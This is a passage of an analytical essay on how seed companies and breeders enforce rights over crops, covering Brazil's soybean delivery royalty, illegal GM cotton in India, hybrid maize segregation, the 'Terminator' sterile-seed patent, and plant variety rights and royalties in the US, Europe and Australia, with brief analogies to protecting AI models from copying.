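Brazil passed a new patent law in 1996, and from August 1999 Monsanto obtained a series of patents there on components of the Roundup Ready technology. But planting the soybeans was still illegal. The government had not definitively approved modified crops, which environmental groups and rural movements opposed. From the late 1990s, farmers in southern Brazil, across the border from Argentina, smuggled in seed and planted it anyway.

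By 2003 Brazil's government had to decide what to do with an unauthorised soybean harvest. Under strong pressure from growers and seed companies, it issued presidential decrees from 2003 to 2006 that allowed farmers to sell each year's crop. A biosafety law legalised the soybeans permanently in 2005.

Legalisation suited Monsanto because farmers could now sell the crop openly to large buyers. After the first decree, the company wrote to Brazilian growers and international trading companies, warning that foreign authorities might confiscate Roundup Ready soybeans if nobody had paid royalties on them. To avoid that, it proposed that traders and crushing plants collect the royalty when farmers delivered grain.

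The farm federation of Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, accepted these terms in April 2005, and the system soon spread nationwide. A smaller growers' association in the state, Aprosoja-RS, says Monsanto imposed it.

### How the delivery royalty worked

Filomeno describes two separate payments. Growers who buy certified seed pay the breeder of the variety through the price of the bag. They pay for Monsanto's gene when they sell the harvest, as a share of the crop's value, although they can also pay in advance. Growers who say their grain does not contain the gene owe nothing for it, but they must pay a fine if a test at the sale finds it.

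Smuggled, saved and newly purchased seed all produce beans with the same gene, so a buyer can use the same test on any delivery without knowing where the seed came from. Monsanto could therefore collect royalties from farmers who had never dealt with the company. It did so through trading firms and crushing plants, which were far fewer than the farms supplying them. Some Australian plant breeders also collect royalties at delivery, though under a different kind of right.

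Brazil's royalty rate was 1% of the crop's value in 2005 and later 2%. For an acre yielding 40 bushels worth $6 each, the royalty would be $2.40 at 1% and $4.80 at 2%. The American fee in McFarling's case was $6.50 for about the same area. Monsanto demanded $15 a ton from Argentine exporters, which would equal 1% only if soybeans sold for $1,500 a ton, several times their usual price. The low rate probably helped the Brazilian system last, since growers had little to gain from a false declaration.

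Many growers still objected to paying at all. Brazil's plant variety law of 1997 lets farmers save seed from their own harvest, much as Argentina's does. The growers argued that Monsanto could not use patents to charge for what this law made free. Three rural unions in Rio Grande do Sul sued in 2009, and unions from 349 other towns later joined them. In April 2012 a judge agreed with the unions, suspended the royalty, and added that the patents had expired. By then, growers had begun paying disputed royalties to the courts instead of to Monsanto, and their deposits reached R$1.7 billion by February 2013, according to Gerbelli (2013).

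Monsanto stopped collecting royalties on the first-generation trait in October 2012 and offered to cancel them permanently for growers who signed individual contracts. The contracts turned out to include terms for its next soybean, and the national farm confederation, which had negotiated the offer, told its members not to sign. The farm federation in Mato Grosso, the largest soybean-producing state, had brought its own suit over the expired patents, but dropped it in July 2013 in return for a 16% discount on next-generation royalties for four years.

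### The 2019 ruling

The unions' case went on to the Superior Court of Justice, which settles how Brazilian courts interpret federal law. The court ruled unanimously for Monsanto on 9 October 2019. According to its official summary, STJ (2019), a modified seed has two kinds of protection. The plant variety law protects the variety, with an exception that lets farmers save seed. Patents protect the inserted gene and the process of inserting it, and the exception does not apply to them.

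Patent exhaustion did not help the farmers either. Brazil's 1996 patent statute rules it out where a buyer uses the product to multiply or commercially propagate living matter. The US Supreme Court later had to work out a similar rule itself in Bowman's case.

Lower courts have to follow the decision, which became final in 2021. Willams (2019), in *Bayer/Monsanto Win Brazilian Seed Patent Challenge*, put the royalties in dispute at about $7.7 billion. Even by Monsanto's account, its first-generation patents expired in 2014, so for future harvests the ruling matters mainly to later traits. According to court records from the Poder Judiciário de Mato Grosso, an association of growers in the state sued in 2021 to limit three patents on those later traits to 20 years from filing and to make Monsanto repay royalties.

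### Unapproved cotton in India

India requires official approval to plant a genetically modified crop. Bt cotton contains genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that make the plant poisonous to bollworms, caterpillars that feed on cotton. In 2001, while Monsanto and its Indian partner Mahyco were waiting for approval, officials found Bt cotton growing in Gujarat. A local company, Navbharat, had sold the seed, and Monsanto and Mahyco accused it of stealing their gene.

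The cotton did well, and the authorities were reluctant to act. According to *Agricultural biotechnology in India* (2005), the government backed down because the large-scale violation had proved good for business. Farmers crossed the illegal cotton with other varieties themselves and kept the plants in the field for nine months instead of six to get more from them. India approved its first Bt cotton in 2002 and an upgraded version in 2006, and later became the world's top cotton producer, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why isn’t India’s government arresting farmers using unapproved herbicide-tolerant GMO cotton seeds?* (2018).

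Once Bt cotton was legal in India, the argument was about its price. Most Indian cotton seed is hybrid, so farmers buy it every year, and Monsanto's joint venture with Mahyco made its money by licensing the Bt trait to Indian seed companies. Under a 2015 order, the national government can cap both the price of a seed packet and the trait fee. The price cap is still in force, and in April 2026 the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare (2026) kept the maximum price of a 475-gram packet at the previous year's level.

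Nuziveedu, one of India's largest seed companies, disputed the fee with the joint venture and lost its licence in 2015. It kept selling Bt cotton, and Monsanto sued for patent infringement. Indian law does not allow patents on plants, seeds or essentially biological processes, but Monsanto argued that its patent claimed only an artificial DNA sequence. In 2018 the Delhi High Court held that the sequence, once inserted, became part of a seed that breeders multiply by ordinary crossing, and it struck down the patent. India's Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2019, ruling that such a technical question needed a full trial with expert evidence. The companies settled in 2021 without a trial. Brazil's judges had meanwhile accepted the distinction between gene and plant that the Delhi court rejected.

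### Herbicide-tolerant cotton without a lawful seller

The quarrel over fees also led Monsanto to withdraw its 2016 application for approval of a newer cotton that tolerates glyphosate as well as resisting insects. Indian farmers obtained the seed anyway. By 2018 many were sowing it openly, and the government, with an election due the following year, did not stop them.

Illegal seed made up nearly a fifth of India's market for modified cotton seed by 2022, according to a news report in Genetic Literacy Project's *With India dragging its feet on approving insect resistant Bt GMO corn* (2022). In a more detailed study, the South Asia Biotechnology Centre later surveyed farmers and ran gene tests in 16 districts across four states. It estimated that farmers grew unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton on 6.5 to 7.2 million acres in the 2025–26 season, according to Business Standard's *Govt should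 allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026).

The Centre gave this as 24% to 30% of India's cotton. The top of that range is doubtful, because official figures from the Press Information Bureau put the cotton area at 11.48 million hectares (about 28.4 million acres), which would make the share 23% to 25%. Two seed industry associations supported the study and used it to call for approval, so they had an interest in a high number. But a smaller survey also suggests that the seed is common. Down To Earth's *Silent spread* reports interviews with more than 80 farming households in five villages in Madhya Pradesh, a state outside the Centre's study. All knew the seed was probably illegal, and nearly half admitted obtaining it.

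Farmers mainly want to save on labour. Weeding an acre by hand costs ₹12,000 to ₹15,000, while controlling weeds with glyphosate costs ₹750 to ₹850, so farmers will pay extra for seed that tolerates glyphosate. The industry's figures imply a price of about ₹1,200 for an illegal packet, against an average of about ₹1,090 for all cotton seed. Copied soybeans spread in Argentina partly because they were cheaper than authorised seed, but in India the copies cost more, and no authorised seed has the trait.

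Illegal seed now also carries newer traits. Jha (2026), in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed*, reports that nearly 42% of the Centre's samples contained four added genes, including one for insect resistance that India has never approved. Buyers of illegal seed have no guarantee of quality and no recourse if it fails. The Centre's president, C. D. Mayee, warned that unmonitored spraying and unapproved genes could produce resistant weeds and pests. Sales of the approved Bt seed fell by 22.3% between 2022 and 2026.

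Mahyco applied for approval of herbicide-tolerant cotton in 2024. In August 2025 a junior agriculture minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, that the regulator was considering a proposal to release it. According to analysts in ChinaTechNews' *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026), the government had still not decided on modified crops by December 2026.

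### Planting bans and payment at delivery

Brazil's restrictions before 2005 and India's today are biosafety rules, meant to keep unapproved plants out of the fields altogether. They therefore resemble controls on a dangerous capability more closely than a royalty system does. They failed to keep the plants out because enforcement would have meant finding and destroying a valuable crop on many farms, which elected governments did not want to do. Brazil legalised the soybeans after farmers had planted them, and India approved Bt cotton the year after it was discovered in Gujarat.

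Rules against planting can work even when farmers value the trait. Monsanto's grower agreements and patents kept most American farmers from replanting the same soybeans. But those farmers could lawfully buy the trait every spring, while growers in Brazil before 2003 could not, and Indian cotton growers still have no lawful source of herbicide tolerance. A ban on planting is probably much more likely to work where people can turn to an authorised supplier than where they would have to go without.

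Payment at delivery recovered money in Brazil because farmers had to sell nearly every commercial crop through a limited number of buyers. Each payment was a share of a harvest already grown, so the payments did nothing to slow the spread of the gene and were never meant to. They also came too late for Monsanto to learn from them who was multiplying the seed.

Access to the grain was not enough by itself to secure royalties. Monsanto used samples taken in Amsterdam to prove where the meal had come from, but it lost because its European patent did not cover meal. Yet Paraguay, where Monsanto had no patent on the gene either, accepted a royalty charged on delivery. Farmers there had also planted smuggled Argentine seed, and Monsanto warned them that it could charge royalties at the ports where their soybeans arrived. Paraguayan farm and trade organisations themselves proposed a payment system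 in September 2004, almost six years before the Court of Justice ruled against Monsanto in the meal case.

Filomeno attributes the difference to politics. Argentina's farm organisations were old and stable, worked together, and presented the dispute as a matter of national sovereignty, while Brazil's were divided between large growers in Mato Grosso and smaller ones in the south. Paraguay's case supports his view that patent law alone cannot explain the outcomes. Still, Argentine growers must have found it easier to resist because they faced no valid domestic patents, while Brazilian growers did for at least part of the period.

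Cotton gins could be a similar control point in India, since farmers sell their cotton to them and they could test the seed when they separate it from the fibre. But a grower who paid a royalty on unapproved cotton would be admitting to an offence, and no company can lawfully license a crop that nobody may plant. The government would have to legalise the cotton before anyone could collect royalties on it, as Brazil did with its soybeans, and that would mean no longer trying to keep it out of the fields.

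## Hybrid and sterile seeds

American seed patents and Brazil's delivery royalty both required people to inspect fields or test grain. A technical lock, a property built into the product that makes copies fail or perform worse, can replace much of that checking. Hybrid maize (corn) has had such a lock since the 1920s, and most American growers buy new seed every year without legal enforcement. Sterile seed, a much stricter lock patented in 1998, has never reached the market. AI developers try a milder lock when they hide a model's reasoning or alter its outputs so that other models learn less from them.

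### Why saved hybrid seed disappoints

A maize plant has two copies of each gene, and the copies may be different versions, or alleles. To make an inbred line, breeders fertilise a plant with its own pollen and repeat this with its offspring for five to seven generations. Each round halves the share of genes whose two copies differ. The resulting line is uniform and breeds true, but it is weak. The first round alone can reduce the plant's vigour by up to half. *Genetic Change in Farmer-Recycled Maize Seed* (Morris, Risopoulos and Beck, 1999) cites an estimate that only one in every 10,000 partly inbred lines that breeders test is ever used in a commercial hybrid.

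Crossing two suitable inbred lines restores the vigour and usually raises yield well above either parent's. Geneticists still disagree about exactly why, but the most widely accepted explanation is that each line has some alleles that do harm only when a plant has two copies, and the other line supplies a good version. Suppose one line is AA for a gene that affects growth and the other is aa, with A the useful, dominant allele. Every seed from the cross is Aa, so the whole field is vigorous and uniform.

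If the farmer saves seed from that field, half the pollen carries A and half carries a, and the same is true of the eggs.

| | Pollen A | Pollen a |
|---|---|---|
| **Egg A** | AA | Aa |
| **Egg a** | Aa | aa |

The saved seed is therefore AA, Aa and aa in a 1:2:1 ratio. This sorting, called segregation, leaves a quarter of the plants without the useful allele. Yield depends on many such genes. Morris and colleagues give an example with five, in which each inbred line has the useful allele for three genes and the hybrid has it for all five. The two lines share one of those genes, and the other four segregate. A saved seed has a three-in-four chance of a useful allele for each of the four, so on average it has 1 + 4 × ¾ = 4 of the five. Saved seeds therefore lose, on average, half of the hybrid's gain over its parents, and only about 32% of them still have all five useful alleles.

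The geneticist Sewall Wright found the same pattern in guinea pigs in 1922. His formula, applied to maize, is

F2 = F1 − (F1 − P) / *n*

where F1 is the hybrid's yield, F2 the yield from its saved seed, P the average yield of the inbred parents, and *n* the number of inbred lines in the hybrid. If two parents average 3 tonnes a hectare and their hybrid gives 8, the saved seed should give 8 − 5/2 = 5.5 tonnes, a loss of 31%. Hybrids made from more lines lose less. A researcher named Neal tested these predictions on maize in 1935, and they were close.

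| Type of hybrid | Inbred lines | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cross | 2 | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| Three-way cross | 3 | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| Double cross | 4 | 15.3% | 15.8% |

### Farmers who save it anyway

Results from later trials varied more. Single crosses lost 24% to 33% of their yield in Malawi, and nine hybrids in Guatemala lost between 8% and 28%. One Mexican hybrid, H-34, lost 25% in one trial and 51% in another. In other Mexican trials, Gaytán-Bautista (2009) found an average loss of 22% for grain but only 8% for forage. Farmers growing forage got a better return on their costs from saved seed than from new seed.

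Nearly all the yield loss comes in the first saved generation. H-34's yield fell by 51%, then recovered to 64% of the original hybrid's yield two generations later. A farmer who can accept the first drop can therefore keep saving seed with little further loss.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of seed and the quality of the field. A hectare of maize takes roughly 25 kilograms of seed. On land where the hybrid yields 6 tonnes, a 22% loss is 1,320 kilograms of grain, so new seed pays for itself unless it costs more than 50 times as much per kilogram as grain. On land that yields 1 tonne, the threshold falls to about ten times. (The Malawi trials found larger percentage losses on unfertilised plots, which would narrow the difference.)

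Poor farmers do save hybrid seed. *Validating a novel genetic technology for hybrid maize seed production* (Hamdziripi, Voss and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as a way of coping with drought years in Zimbabwe. Some saved hybrids in Malawi still yielded more than the local variety. Farmers in lowland Mexico cross the descendants of commercial hybrids with one another to produce "home-made" hybrids that often beat traditional maize.

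### What farmers got in exchange

Hybrids' share of the American maize crop rose from 13% in 1937 to 88% in 1945, according to Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*. The usual explanation is that hybrids yielded 10% to 15% more than the maize they replaced, and the extra yield was worth more to most growers than free seed.

The economic historian Richard Sutch disputes this for the early years, arguing in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He credits the early sales to a publicity campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Droughts then led other farmers to switch. This may well explain why farmers first bought hybrids, but a campaign in the 1930s cannot explain why they were still paying for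 the seed decades later.

Monthly Review makes a different criticism, that research money went to hybrids while breeders almost abandoned other kinds of maize. This is harder to answer, because nobody knows how much the same investment would have improved maize that farmers could save. But farmers had to choose from the seeds available, and the hybrids were better.

Companies are now trying to bring the same arrangement to wheat. Wheat normally fertilises itself, so farmers can save seed with little loss, and crossing it on a commercial scale has been too expensive. Bill Berzonsky, a hybrid wheat breeder at BASF, told John Deere's magazine that wheat acreage "is huge but there's little demand for seed". AgWeb's *Corteva’s Hybrid Wheat Aims to Close the Yield Gap* reports that Corteva, an American seed company, plans a small launch of hybrid wheat in 2027, centred on Kansas. Growers who switch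 would have to give up saving seed. In return, the company promises yields 10% to 20% higher, according to Morrison (2026) in *Corteva bets hybrid wheat breakthrough can crack decades-old commercial challenge*.

### Guarding the parents

The hybrid's protection against copying does not extend to its inbred parents. An AA plant fertilised with AA pollen produces only AA seed, so anyone who obtains both parent lines can make the hybrid indefinitely. Seed companies keep these lines as trade secrets, but they have to plant them side by side in open fields to produce the hybrid seed they sell.

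Mo Hailong, who worked for the Chinese agricultural group DBN, took part in a long-running scheme to steal parent seed from DuPont Pioneer and Monsanto fields in Iowa and elsewhere. The Justice Department says the investigation began when Pioneer's security staff noticed suspicious activity. In October 2016, a judge sentenced Mo to three years in prison and ordered the forfeiture of two farms that he and others had bought and used in the scheme, according to Agri-Pulse (2016). Pioneer still needed guards and the criminal law to protect its production fields, but it didn't need them for every farm that bought its seed.

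Parent lines also need protection from genetic change. In the 1980s, Zambian officials found that yields of a popular hybrid, SR52, varied by more than 21% between batches of seed. Its inbred parent lines had become impure.

A hybrid also gives little protection to a single valuable gene. Suppose the A in the earlier cross stands for herbicide resistance. Three-quarters of the saved seed would still have it, and a farmer could spray the field to kill the plants without it, as Bowman did with his soybeans. Yield falls in the next generation because it depends on a combination of many genes, but most of the plants still inherit a single dominant gene. The herbicide-tolerance gene spread through India's illegal cotton even though most Indian cotton seed is hybrid.

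### The "Terminator" patent

In March 1998 Delta and Pine Land, a Mississippi cotton-seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture announced a patent on plants that would grow normally but produce seed unable to germinate. Such methods are called genetic use restriction technology, and campaigners nicknamed this one "Terminator". In *Control of plant gene expression*, the inventors Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues describe a system with three added genes.

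1. The first makes a toxin called saporin, which comes from the soapwort plant and stops a cell from producing proteins. Its promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, works only late in the development of a seed. A piece of blocking DNA separates the promoter from the gene, so at first the plant makes no toxin.
2. The second makes Cre, an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. Cre recognises short sequences called lox sites at both ends of the blocking DNA and cuts out everything between them.
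3. The third, from bacteria, makes a repressor protein that keeps the Cre gene switched off. The antibiotic tetracycline stops the repressor from working.

Without tetracycline, the blocking DNA stays in place, so the company can multiply its seed for as many generations as it likes. It treats the seed with tetracycline before selling it. The plant cells then make Cre, which removes the blocking DNA and joins the toxin gene to its promoter. The promoter is still inactive, so the farmer's crop grows as usual. The promoter switches on only when the new seeds are almost mature, and the toxin then kills the embryos inside them.

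The patent also describes a version that needs no tetracycline. One parent line has the blocked toxin gene and the other has the gene for Cre, and both lines are fertile. Crossing them combines the two genes, and the resulting crop produces dead seed.

The inventors had put parts of the system into tobacco and cotton, but said they had yet to assemble all of it in one plant. They also worried that a "leaky" promoter might switch on early and kill the plant before harvest.

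### Arguments over built-in sterility

The campaign group ETC Group objected to the patent within weeks. In *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), it pointed out that the patent covered every plant species, including conventionally bred varieties. Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, took his concerns to Monsanto's board in June 1999 because the company had agreed to merge with Delta and Pine Land. Halweil's *Monsanto drops the terminator* reports that Conway feared for the estimated 80% of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America who depended on saved seed.

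The history *Breeding confusion* recounts that activists often explained sterile seed by comparing it with hybrids. Sterile seed would be worse for farmers than the hybrids they had used for decades, because saved hybrid seed still grows. A family that cannot buy seed after a drought or during a war can plant saved hybrid seed and harvest something, whereas sterile seed would leave them with no crop. This is the strongest reason to worry about food security. The cross that spoils saved hybrid seed also raises the yield, while sterility has no benefit for the farmer who buys the seed.

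Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chief executive, answered that seed sales have to pay for research into better varieties, an argument seed companies also make for patents. That is plausible for crops like wheat, where breeders have few customers because farmers save seed. It is less persuasive for soybeans in the United States, where Monsanto was already selling seed profitably under patents and contracts.

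Another concern was that pollen from treated plants, in which the toxin gene is no longer blocked, can carry the gene to a neighbour's field. Seeds formed from that pollen would die too. The neighbour could still sell the grain, but if they saved it for planting, the next crop would have gaps. The damage would be slight in crops that mostly fertilise themselves and greater in maize, where more than 95% of fertilisation is usually between plants. It would not build up over generations, because the dead seeds could not pass on the gene.

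Defenders of the technology see it as an advantage that the same process would stop engineered genes from establishing themselves outside the field. The patent mentions preventing crops from escaping or reseeding by accident. *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a review of ways to contain engineered genes, still sees great potential in sterile seed for plants that growers can multiply without seed, such as poplar and switchgrass. Another review, *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming*, points to the method's higher cost, the need for an outside chemical, and the difficulty of propagating the crop. Containment is a better argument for sterility in a poplar plantation than in a food crop that poor farmers replant.

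### A pledge and a moratorium

Monsanto backed down in October 1999, when Shapiro promised in his *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (1999) that the company would not commercialise sterile seed. Monsanto gave up little by promising this, because it did not yet own the technology, and Shapiro said it was at least five years from the market and was unsure it would ever work commercially. Graham (2001) adds in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* that the company's image and share price were suffering.

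Shapiro did not rule out a lock that would disable only the engineered trait and leave the seed able to grow. By 2005 Monsanto had also narrowed the pledge on its website to food crops, which would have excluded cotton, Delta and Pine Land's main business. Letters published by ETC Group (2006) show that campaigners challenged the company over the change.

India had banned the technology in 1998. In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, adopted a decision that covered both sterile seed and trait-only locks. It recommended that governments approve no field tests until scientific data could justify them, and no commercial use until they had assessed the effects on biodiversity, food security and health. The decision is only a recommendation, although campaigners and many diplomats call it a moratorium. The United States has never joined the treaty.

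The members returned to the question in Brazil in March 2006. New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland supported a reference to case-by-case risk assessment, while Malaysia, speaking for a large group of developing countries, wanted it removed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006). The members removed the reference, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 8 Decision VIII/23* reaffirmed the 2000 position.

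No company has ever sold sterile seed of this kind. Both reviews of containment methods partly attribute this to public opposition. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* notes that companies had promoted the technology mainly to protect intellectual property in foreign agriculture, and suggests that the controversy may have deterred industry from other built-in containment methods. Sterile seed would have been worth most to Monsanto in places like Argentina, where the company had no patent to enforce, but it would also have taken away farmers' existing right to save seed there.

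### How reliable a lock has to be

Segregation happens in every field of hybrid maize, and the farmer cannot switch it off. The tetracycline system would depend on treating every seed successfully. Suppose the treatment failed in 1% of soybeans, and each bushel planted returned 60. One bushel of treated seed would produce 60 bushels, of which about 0.6 could still grow. Planted without further treatment, those beans would yield about 36 bushels of fully fertile seed at the next harvest, compared with 3,600 without the system. Because the stock grows sixtyfold each season, that hundredfold reduction would delay copying by little more than a year.

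Few people would plant 100 beans to get one that grows if they could buy ordinary seed. Someone determined to obtain a trait that nobody would sell them might do so, or might steal untreated seed, in which the lock is not active.

A lock can replace policing, but it lasts only if it works reliably, users cannot remove it, and buyers and governments accept it. Hybrid maize meets those conditions well enough for a seed company, which can afford to lose some sales to farmers who replant. Sterile seed met so much opposition that nobody learned how well it would work in farmers' fields.

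## Plant variety rights and payment for saved seed

Farmers can replant seed saved from most wheat, barley and soybeans without the yield loss they would get with hybrid maize. Many countries therefore protect breeders of these crops with plant variety rights, under laws that usually let farmers save seed but sometimes make them pay for it.

A plant variety right gives a breeder temporary control over the multiplication and sale of one named variety. The breeder must show that the variety is new, clearly different from known varieties, uniform from plant to plant and stable from one generation to the next. Unlike a patent applicant, the breeder does not have to show an inventive step. The right is also narrower than Monsanto's patents, which covered a gene in every variety that carried it. Other breeders may cross a protected variety with their own plants and, in most cases, sell the result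 without permission or payment.

Most countries with plant variety rights belong to UPOV, the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, whose treaty dates from 1961. Argentina and Brazil follow the treaty's 1978 version. The United States and the European Union follow a later version, the *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1991), which gives breeders more rights.

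| | 1978 version | 1991 version |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that need the breeder's permission | Producing seed for sale, offering it and selling it | Any multiplication, as well as selling, exporting, importing or storing seed |
| Replanting saved seed on the same farm | Needs no permission | Needs permission unless national law makes an exception |
| Harvested grain | Usually outside the right | Covered if it came from unauthorised seed and the breeder had no reasonable chance to claim earlier |
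| Slightly altered versions of the variety | Rivals may sell them freely | The first breeder's permission is needed |

### The American exemption and its limits

The US Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 let farmers replant saved seed without paying. It also let them sell some of that seed to other farmers, as long as both buyer and seller mainly grew crops for purposes other than seed. The Act did not make clear how much they could sell.

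Dennis and Becky Winterboer, who farmed 800 acres in Iowa, relied on that exemption to run a seed business. In 1990 they planted 265 acres with two soybean varieties belonging to the seed company Asgrow and sold the entire saleable crop as seed. The 10,529 bushels were enough to plant 10,000 acres, according to the opinion in *Asgrow Seed Company v. Winterboer* (1995, FindLaw). They charged an average of $8.70 a bushel, while Asgrow charged $16.20 to $16.80. Asgrow sent a local farmer to buy 40 bags, tested the beans and sued.

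The Federal Circuit thought a farmer could sell up to half of each protected crop as seed. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was "quite impossible to make complete sense of the provision", but concluded that farmers could sell only seed they had saved to replant their own land. Replanting the Winterboers' 800 acres at their usual rate would have taken about 840 bushels, or 8% of what they sold. They could lawfully have sold even that much only if they had saved it to replant and then changed their plans.

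Congress had already removed the right to sell saved seed, but only for newer certificates. Farmers kept the right to replant it on their own farms for free, according to the current law on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The 1994 amendments also included an exhaustion rule, under which an authorised sale frees the buyer to use the seed or crop "unless the act involves further propagation of the variety", according to another govinfo text. Congress had therefore written into variety law much the same distinction that the Supreme Court later applied to Bowman's patented beans.

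### Paying less for saved seed in Europe

The European Union's 1994 regulation lets farmers replant their own harvest of listed cereals, potatoes, fodder, oil and fibre crops, but not hybrids. Small farmers pay nothing, while others must pay the breeder a fee "sensibly lower" than the usual licence fee for producing seed of the same variety. The regulation, quoted in the EU Court of Justice's *Schulin v STV* (2003), leaves breeders to monitor compliance themselves.

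Monitoring is difficult because nobody can tell by examining a wheat plant whether it grew from bought or saved seed. Saatgut-Treuhandverwaltung (STV), a company that collects fees for German breeders, tried to solve this by questioning farmers. It asked one farmer, Christian Schulin, whether he had grown any of 525 varieties in the 1997–98 season, though it had no evidence that he had used any of them. STV argued that it could not otherwise find the farmers who owed money.

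The Court of Justice ruled that a farmer has a duty to answer a breeder only if the breeder has some indication that the farmer has replanted, or will replant, the variety. The judges accepted that such an indication would be hard to obtain, so they allowed a purchase of the variety's seed to count. Breeders could require their distributors to record buyers' names and addresses. Those records would identify many potential seed savers, but not someone who had bought the seed illegally from a neighbour.

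Farmers who conceal saved seed lose the reduced rate. In the Geistbeck case of 2012, the Court based compensation on the full licence fee, but Mondaq's *Use of farm saved seed without fulfilling the obligation to provide information* points out that breeders discover false declarations only by chance. Suppose the full fee for some seed is €10 and the reduced payment is €5. A farmer who declares the seed pays €5, while one who hides it pays €10 if caught and nothing otherwise. Before legal costs, hiding the seed therefore saves money on average if the chance of being caught is below one in two. STV wanted to charge repeat offenders four times the licence fee, which would lower that threshold to one in eight. In 2023 the Court refused to allow this without proof of an equivalent loss, according to a farmers' group statement published by ARC2020 (2023).

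Euroseeds, the European seed industry's lobby, says in *Position Farm Saved Seed* (2011, updated 2025) that Schulin and a similar ruling made breeders' rights practically unenforceable, and that most member states have no effective system for collecting the payments. Schievelbein (2026) reports in *Nachbaustreit ohne Ende?* that nearly half of Germany's harvest grows from saved seed, and that breeders say they can collect on only about half of that. By those figures, roughly a quarter of the harvest comes from saved seed that earns breeders nothing. Some of this may be lawful, since small farms are exempt.

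### From the farmer to the grain trader

German breeders have since pursued the companies that buy the grain. In one case, several farmers had illegally traded part of their harvest as seed, and a large trader had bought the crop grown from it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2023 that the trader should have looked into where the grain came from, but did not explain how. Some traders then threatened to penalize farmers or withhold payment unless they signed declarations.

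STV offered farmers a free certificate if they entered details of everything they grew and either uploaded evidence or agreed to inspections. In return, it promised not to make variety-right claims against a trader who held the certificate, even if the grain turned out to be unlawful. Schievelbein, who is critical of the fees, sees this as an indirect way to get information that breeders could not demand from farmers themselves. One trader wrote to 3,100 farmers about the certificate in 2025 and had received 200 replies by the time it described the response. The German farmers' union, DBV (2025), objected that the Federal Court had required traders to inquire, not to use STV's form.

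Two rulings by a regional court in Düsseldorf have strengthened STV's position, though STV acknowledges that neither is final. According to STV's *Erntegut-Urteil* (2026), the court held a trader liable in June 2026 for unlawfully grown grain, even though the farmer had signed a declaration that the seed was lawful. The breeder was entitled to an order stopping the sales regardless of the trader's precautions, and the court repeated this in a second case in July. STV also says that farmers used its certificate to market the harvest from 45% of Germany's potato, cereal and legume area in 2025, but this does not show how much more money breeders received.

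France has collected payment at delivery for longer. Farmers there save seed for 50% to 55% of the bread wheat area, and buyers charge €1.10 on each tonne of bread wheat delivered, according to INRAE's *Royalties on farm saved seeds*. Farms producing less than 92 tonnes of cereals a year do not have to pay for saved seed. Buyers can collect a flat charge on grain without finding out which fields grew from saved seed, and STV lost Schulin's case over that question.

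### Australian end-point royalties

Australian breeders collect an end-point royalty on the harvest, similar to Brazil's delivery royalty on a patented gene, but each variety has its own rate. According to slides from Australia's intellectual property office, published by UPOV, selling the first bag exhausts the breeder's right in that seed but not in crops grown from later, farm-saved generations.

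The South Australian government's *Plant breeder's rights* (PIRSA) put typical rates at A$3 to A$5 a tonne around 2018, and up to A$10 for varieties in high demand. For example, a grower might harvest 2,500 tonnes from 1,000 hectares of a wheat variety with a rate of A$4 a tonne.

| Use of the harvest | Tonnes | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to a grain buyer | 2,400 | A$9,600 |
| Fed to the farm's own livestock | 40 | A$160 |
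| Kept to plant next season | 60 | None |
| Total | 2,500 | A$9,760 |

If wheat sells for A$350 a tonne, the buyer owes A$840,000, deducts A$9,600 for the breeder and pays the grower A$830,400. The royalty is about 1.1% of the sale. A drought that halved the harvest would roughly halve the royalty, so the breeder shares some of the grower's risk.

Grain Central reports that seed kept for replanting is exempt from end point royalties (EPRs). Growers must pay them on grain used as feed, even if it never leaves the farm, according to Wells (2021) in *Grower payment of EPRs due on grain regardless of end use*. The grower in this example would have to declare those 40 tonnes and pay the royalty on them separately. Grain Trade Australia's *Support breeding innovation by complying with EPR requirements* explains that buyers who deduct royalties automatically can earn a collection fee, while others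 can send their sales records to the breeders' collectors, who invoice the grower.

Most grain varieties grown in Australia now carry an end point royalty, according to GroundCover's *Mungbeans move to end point royalty system*. *Simpler harvest declaration coming amid wider EPR reforms* (Alsop, 2025) reports that compliance has slipped to an estimated 70–75% for wheat and barley and 45–50% for pulses. If those percentages apply to tonnage, a breeder who needs an average of A$4 from every tonne of wheat has to charge between A$5.30 and A$5.70, and the growers who comply cover the shortfall left by those who don't.

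Growers can avoid the charge by declaring a different variety. Stock Journal's *Crop breeders raise end point royalty concerns* reports that breeders have complained about this. Other growers may not realise that they have failed to pay. Breeders have responded by simplifying the annual harvest declaration, which no longer requires sales data. This should reduce mistakes more than deliberate avoidance.

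### Essentially derived varieties

The 1978 treaty let breeders use a rival's variety to develop new ones, so someone could take a successful rose, find a mutant with flowers of another colour, and sell it as a new variety while owing the original breeder nothing. The 1991 version extended the original breeder's right to such "essentially derived" varieties. This rule is the closest legal precedent for deciding when a changed copy still counts as a descendant, a question that also arises in tests of AI model ancestry.

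A variety is essentially derived if it meets three conditions, which UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) sets out and interprets.

1. It comes predominantly from the first variety, directly or through other varieties, and keeps the essential characteristics that result from the first variety's genes.
2. It is clearly distinguishable from the first variety. (The treaty covers indistinguishable copies separately.)
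3. It matches the first variety in those characteristics, except for differences caused by the act of derivation.

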